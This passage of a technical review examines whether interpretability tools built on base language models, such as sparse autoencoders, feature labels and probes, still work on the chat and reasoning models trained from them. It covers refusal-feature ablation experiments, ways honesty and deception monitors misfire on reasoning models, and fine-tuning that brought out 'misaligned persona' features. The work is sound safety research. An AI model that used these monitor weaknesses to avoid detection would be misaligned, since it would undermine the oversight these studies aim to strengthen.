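The opening claim holds for most of the released pairs, although rounding hides many of the changes. Each "so" after it introduces a separate inference that could be wrong.

### Small edits that change behaviour

A model can behave differently after very few of its weights change, as a network with only six weights can show:

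$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = w_1 h_1 - w_2 h_2$$

Suppose $h_1$ measures signs of a mistake and $h_2$ measures signs that the answer is complete. The network writes "Wait" if $s$ is above zero and otherwise gives its answer. With inputs of 2.01 and −0.01 and both output weights at 1, $h_1$ is 2.00 and $h_2$ is 2.02. Then $s$ is −0.02, so the network gives its answer. If training raises $w_1$ by two bf16 steps, to about 1.016, $s$ rises to about 0.01 and the network writes "Wait".

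Five of the six weights are unchanged, and so are $h_1$ and $h_2$. A probe that reads $h_1$ and $h_2$ would work exactly as before, but the network now uses the same information differently. The output flips only when there is a near-tie. With inputs of 2 and −1, $s$ stays close to −2 and the output doesn't flip. But a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, so it will probably hit some near-ties, and after each flip it continues from different text.

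Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, changed the behaviour of three R1-Distill reasoning models by editing a small share of their weights. The models often got problems wrong when their chains of thought were very short. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 GSM8K problems and separated out the chains longer than 1,000 tokens and those shorter than 100. They then subtracted the average activations of the short chains from those of the long ones to get a direction for reasoning length.

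They then measured how far each attention head pushed the activations towards the short end, and edited the 2% of heads that pushed hardest. If $W$ is a head's output matrix and $\hat v$ is the length direction scaled to size 1, the edit is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W\,(I - \hat v \hat v^\top)$$

After the edit, the head can't write anything along $\hat v$, but the rest of its output is the same. In the first version of the paper, the edits affected 0.1% of each model's weights. (A later version edits about 4% of heads and 0.2% of weights.) The table shows accuracy in the first version:

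| Model | GSM8K, before and after | MATH500, before and after | Shortest 5% of answers to the hardest MATH problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90.8%, 93.5% | 91.5%, 91.8% | 89.4%, 95.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.3%, 89.0% | 87.3%, 87.6% | 78.6%, 95.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.2%, 83.3% | 82.2%, 82.7% | 91.5%, 93.8% |

The GSM8K gains are well outside the variation between the ten runs behind each figure, but the MATH500 gains are within it. The last column is harder to interpret because the shortest 5% of answers after the edit may belong to different problems than the shortest 5% before it. As a side effect, the edit raised the smallest model's score on a multiple-choice test of elementary mathematics from 68.5% to 86.2%, apparently in part because the model stopped ignoring the answer options.

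Sun and colleagues chose these weights for their effect, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the changes from reinforcement learning matter. It does show that changing only a few weights can change a model's behaviour. It also shows that a circuit can change while its features remain. The length direction still exists in the edited model, and other heads can still write to it, but a description of the original model that names the edited heads as a cause of short reasoning is wrong for the edited model.

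### Moving a dictionary from a base model to a chat model

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version, which had been further trained to follow instructions. They then applied each SAE to the other model, replacing a middle layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and measured how much the model's loss on web text rose. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the token that actually came next.

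Mistral-7B-Instruct had a loss of 1.70 without an SAE, 1.78 with its own SAE, and 1.80 with the base model's SAE, so the base SAE increased the loss only slightly more than the chat model's own. However, the base SAE explained only 61% of the variation in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat SAE, and it used 126 features per token, compared with 101.

The gap looks even smaller under another common measure, which compares each SAE with setting the layer's activations to zero. Zeroing the layer raises the loss to 10.37, and both SAEs recover about 99% of the lost performance. Kissane and colleagues warn that this is a very unrealistic baseline.

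The SAEs failed in two cases. The first was a few very large activations, mostly at the start of a text or on line breaks. These made up under 1% of the total, and the team left them out of most tests. The second was the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, where the base SAE failed on a model whose weights differ unusually much from its base's. The second case is encouraging for using base SAEs on models trained with reinforcement learning, which usually changes weights less than SFT does.

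Kutsyk and colleagues later found that how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model can be reused on a further-trained version depends on the language model, according to a summary in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025). A base SAE fitted a version of Mistral 7B trained on mathematics reasonably well, but it fitted a version of Gemma 2B trained on code badly.

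Repairing a base SAE can take little extra training. Kissane and colleagues trained their Mistral SAE on a further 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, and it then matched an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. The repaired SAE also handled the very large activations. They didn't check whether its features were as easy to interpret.

### New text can matter more than new weights

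An SAE trained on a base model can fit the further-trained model badly because the weights have changed or because the model is processing a different kind of text. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated these causes in six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on each base model's activations from web text. Testing the same base model on chat conversations raised the share of variation in activations that the SAEs failed to explain by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on those conversations added another 2–3%.

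So changing the text hurt the SAE about twice as much as changing the weights. This could be a serious problem for a reasoning model, because its long chains of thought are unlike most web pages. An SAE might fit them badly even if reinforcement learning had changed nothing. To find out how much of the error comes from training, researchers can also test the SAE on the base model's activations when it is run on text the reasoning model wrote.

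The Qwen2.5 models showed very little loss of fit from either change. Galichin and colleagues think this is because the Qwen2.5 base models had already trained on a lot of conversation. Many public reasoning models come from Qwen bases, so tests on them might overstate how well SAEs transfer in other families.

An SAE's features also depend on its training text. Chen, Engels and Tegmark cite a finding that SAEs trained on chat data captured refusal of requests, while SAEs trained on a general text collection did not. Galichin and colleagues add that even a base model's SAEs can approximate the refusal direction when trained on chat data. Researchers might be able to do the same for reasoning by training a base model's SAE on chains of thought.

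Circuits are harder to transfer than single-layer features. To trace a computation through several layers, researchers need an SAE at each one, and the errors build up. Chen, Engels and Tegmark inserted existing SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B, the model those SAEs were made for. The loss was 3.55 with SAEs at three layers and 7.83 with SAEs at seven, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 3% and 0.04% for the correct next token. Using SAEs from a different model would add to this already large error.

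Training small low-rank adapters to make the model fit its SAEs better then lowered the losses to 2.45 and 2.78, with the SAEs themselves unchanged. A modest change to a model's weights can therefore greatly change how well a fixed SAE fits, although reinforcement learning does not optimize for that fit.

### Old features at new moments

Galichin and colleagues attribute the success of base SAEs to feature drift, their term for training that keeps the old features but changes when they fire. They looked at tokens where the base and chat activations clearly differed, 13% to 17% of the total depending on the layer. On these tokens, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either one was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since each model has 100 active features per token, the two shared between about 18 and 67 of them.

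Some of this turnover may be trivial, because the SAE keeps exactly the 100 strongest features and a slight change can swap those near the cutoff. The base SAE's average squared reconstruction error on these tokens was 30% to 70% of the average squared distance between the two models' activations, so it captured only part of what was new in the chat model.

Their refusal experiment on Gemma 2 2B is better evidence, because it tests what the features do. The chat model refuses harmful requests and the base model doesn't. The team computed the chat model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Using a single SAE from the base model, they then picked the 64 features that best separated harmful from harmless requests, once from the chat model's activations and once from the base model's. They combined each set into the best approximation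 of the refusal direction and tested it on the chat model:

| Model used to pick the features | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |

The base SAE contained features that control refusal in the chat model, so it was still useful for studying that model. But only 5 of the 64 features were on both the base-model and chat-model lists. A researcher who had studied only the base model would have picked mostly the wrong features, and removing them would have left most refusals in place.

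These results call for caution because they cover only one behaviour in one small chat model. The team also read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a line break in a plainer prompt, which may explain part of the difference between the lists. A similarity of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the squared length of the refusal direction unexplained. Galichin and colleagues name reasoning as a case that still needs testing.

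Still, the experiment shows how an accurate account of a base model can leave out what matters most. For example, a feature might fire when a text describes something dangerous and, in the base model, make words about danger more likely. After chat training, the same feature might also trigger a refusal. The original description would still be true but would not help predict the refusal.

Ward and colleagues studied a similar case, a backtracking direction that worked in the distilled model but not in its base. If Venhoff and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use its existing abilities, interpretability tools developed on the base model should carry over well, but descriptions of the base model will tend to omit what training changed.

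### Dictionaries for reasoning models

In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) provide an indirect test of reuse. They started with Tina, a set of small models their group had made by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They trained an SAE on a Tina model's activations, inserted it into R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and froze it. They then trained low-rank adapters so that the model would give nearly the same outputs with the SAE as without it, and removed the SAE.

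The resulting models were about as good at reasoning as the Tina models. The method also worked when the SAE came from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the models produced that way reportedly kept more than 97% of the performance of the model trained by reinforcement learning. For this purpose, an SAE from before reinforcement learning could replace one from after it. This fits with the small feature changes found with crosscoders in such models.

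Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the method extracts reasoning ability through the SAE. But R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B could already reason before the procedure. If it had scored 45% and a Tina model 48%, for example, it would have kept 94% of Tina's performance with no further training. The SAE's training examples also put the final answer directly between the thinking tags, with no reasoning, so they provide little evidence about how a dictionary handles long chains of thought. In a control, ordinary SFT on the same examples without an SAE failed to bring out meaningful reasoning. This suggests the procedure has some effect, but its success may not depend on features specific to reasoning.

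If training has rotated the activations slightly, a simple conversion could repair older tools. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit a map of the form

$$h_{\text{second}} \approx A\,h_{\text{first}} + c$$

and use it to carry an SAE's weights from one model to another of a different size. Probes and steering vectors also kept most of their usefulness after conversion. A base model and its reasoning version should be an easier case, since they have the same architecture and similar weights. But the map only shows where a feature lies in the second model. It can't show that the feature now fires at different times or triggers a new behaviour.

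Training a new SAE on the reasoning model avoids the transfer problem but makes comparison harder. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two SAEs on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one for answers with a chain of thought and one for answers without. They found that a few very strong features dominated in answers with a chain of thought, while activity was more spread out in answers without one. However, the SAEs differed in training text, number of tokens and batch size, so some of the contrast may come from how they were trained.

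Cheng and colleagues also suppressed the three features with the most total activity. This damaged the model's mathematical formatting, and suppressing one of the features made the model ramble. They conclude that reasoning and formatting depend on overlapping representations. But the most active features may only reflect the very large activations that Delisle and Tan studied. Removing such features could damage almost anything the model does, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning specifically.

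### Features that respond to a few words

A feature can have the wrong label even if it carries over perfectly. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing how strongly features fire on worked solutions and on ordinary text. But words such as "Wait" and "Let's" are also common in worked solutions, so the comparison may find features that only detect those words.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested sparse autoencoder features on 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They found the words that activated each feature most strongly, inserted a few of those words into ordinary text and measured the change in the feature's activation. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded.

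R1-Distill-Llama-8B was the only reasoning model in the main results, which used an SAE trained on reasoning and chat text. The table shows how its 100 candidate features responded. The size of the effect is the change in average activation divided by the standard deviation:

| Response to the inserted words | Mathematics solutions | General questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Large (0.8 or more) | 46 | 25 |
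| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12 | 14 |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 19 | 20 |
| Negligible | 23 | 41 |

The headline range of 45% to 90% includes small effects. It also uses the strongest response among several ways of inserting the words, which makes a response easier to find. The range across the main results is 23% to 66% for large effects alone, which still leaves many features with doubtful labels.

Ma and colleagues offer a reason why SAEs would favour such words. Suppose a reasoning passage adds 1.0 to the activations along a "wait" direction, and the reasoning itself adds about 0.1 along each of 100 other directions, varying with the problem. The two parts have equal magnitude. If an L1 penalty subtracts 0.2 from every feature, the "wait" feature keeps a strength of 0.8, but nearly all of the others fall to zero, so the SAE loses most of the reasoning.

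The team next examined 248 features that had passed the insertion test. For each feature, a language model tried to write ordinary text that activated it and to paraphrase reasoning passages so that they no longer activated it. After these tests, none of the 248 met the paper's definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

To pass, a feature has to stay inactive on all superficially similar text and stay active under every rewording, through up to ten rounds of attempts to find a counterexample. This standard is demanding, and it isn't clear that any single feature would meet it. The paper acknowledges that reasoning could be spread over many features. The researchers also cut their texts into 64-token pieces, which are too short to contain most of what happens in a long chain of thought, such as returning to an assumption from a page earlier.

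They also strengthened three of the features in Gemma 3 12B, but none improved accuracy on AIME or GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. Strengthening one lowered the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This probably stopped the model from giving usable answers, so the drop doesn't show that the feature was important for reasoning.

Labels like these could mislead someone who compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. For example, JustRL's "Wait" feature fired less often after training. If the feature were labeled "self-correction", the drop would suggest that the model had become less careful, when it may only have stopped writing a word that wasn't helping.

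One proposed remedy is to use the scores from reinforcement learning to choose an SAE's training data. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) notes that ordinary SAE training does not favor features that separate good reasoning from bad, and instead trains SAEs on activations from high-scoring and low-scoring GRPO answers. This approach is vulnerable to the confound in the title. A model that reaches the length limit before finishing its answer gets no reward, so a feature for "good reasoning" might only detect that the solution is finished.

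### Probes and safety claims

A probe for honesty or harmful intent needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and the right threshold can differ between the base and reasoning models even if the probe's direction doesn't. Suppose that on the base model, a probe's scores average 0 on honest text and 4 on deceptive text, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm is set at 2. About 2.3% of honest texts set it off. If the reasoning model's style adds 1.5 to every score, the probe separates the two groups as well as before, but 31% of honest texts now set off the alarm, which a measure of separation alone would not show.

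Long answers make false alarms more common too. If a monitor wrongly flags one token in a thousand, and the errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 18% of 200-token answers and in 99% of 5,000-token answers. So the threshold needs to be set using the reasoning model's own chains of thought.

Honesty probes may also stop indicating whether a model is honest. Researchers often train these probes on true and false statements. A reasoning model may write a false statement while testing an assumption, then correct it after reaching a contradiction. The probe could correctly classify the statement as false even though the model hasn't deceived anyone.

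Interpretability tools built for a base model may still work on the reasoning model trained from it. SAEs often survive chat training, which can change more of a model than reinforcement learning does, and brief further training can repair some of the failures. Crosscoders also find few features that reinforcement learning added. It therefore makes sense to try a base SAE on a reasoning model and measure its error on long answers before training a new one.

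A sceptic can accept all of this and still reject safety conclusions drawn from the base model alone. The clearest reason is the refusal experiment, where the same dictionary worked on both models, but the features that mattered in the chat model were not the ones a study of the base model would have picked. To support a claim that a reasoning model is safe, researchers have to apply the interpretability tool to that model, on the kind of text it writes, and check that changing the features it finds changes the model's behaviour.

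The same problem arises when training makes a model worse. Galichin and colleagues cite 2025 research by another team, which found "misaligned persona" features in base models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened these features, and the models then misbehaved in many unrelated situations. A dictionary from the base model could have helped catch this, but only if someone had used it on the fine-tuned model.
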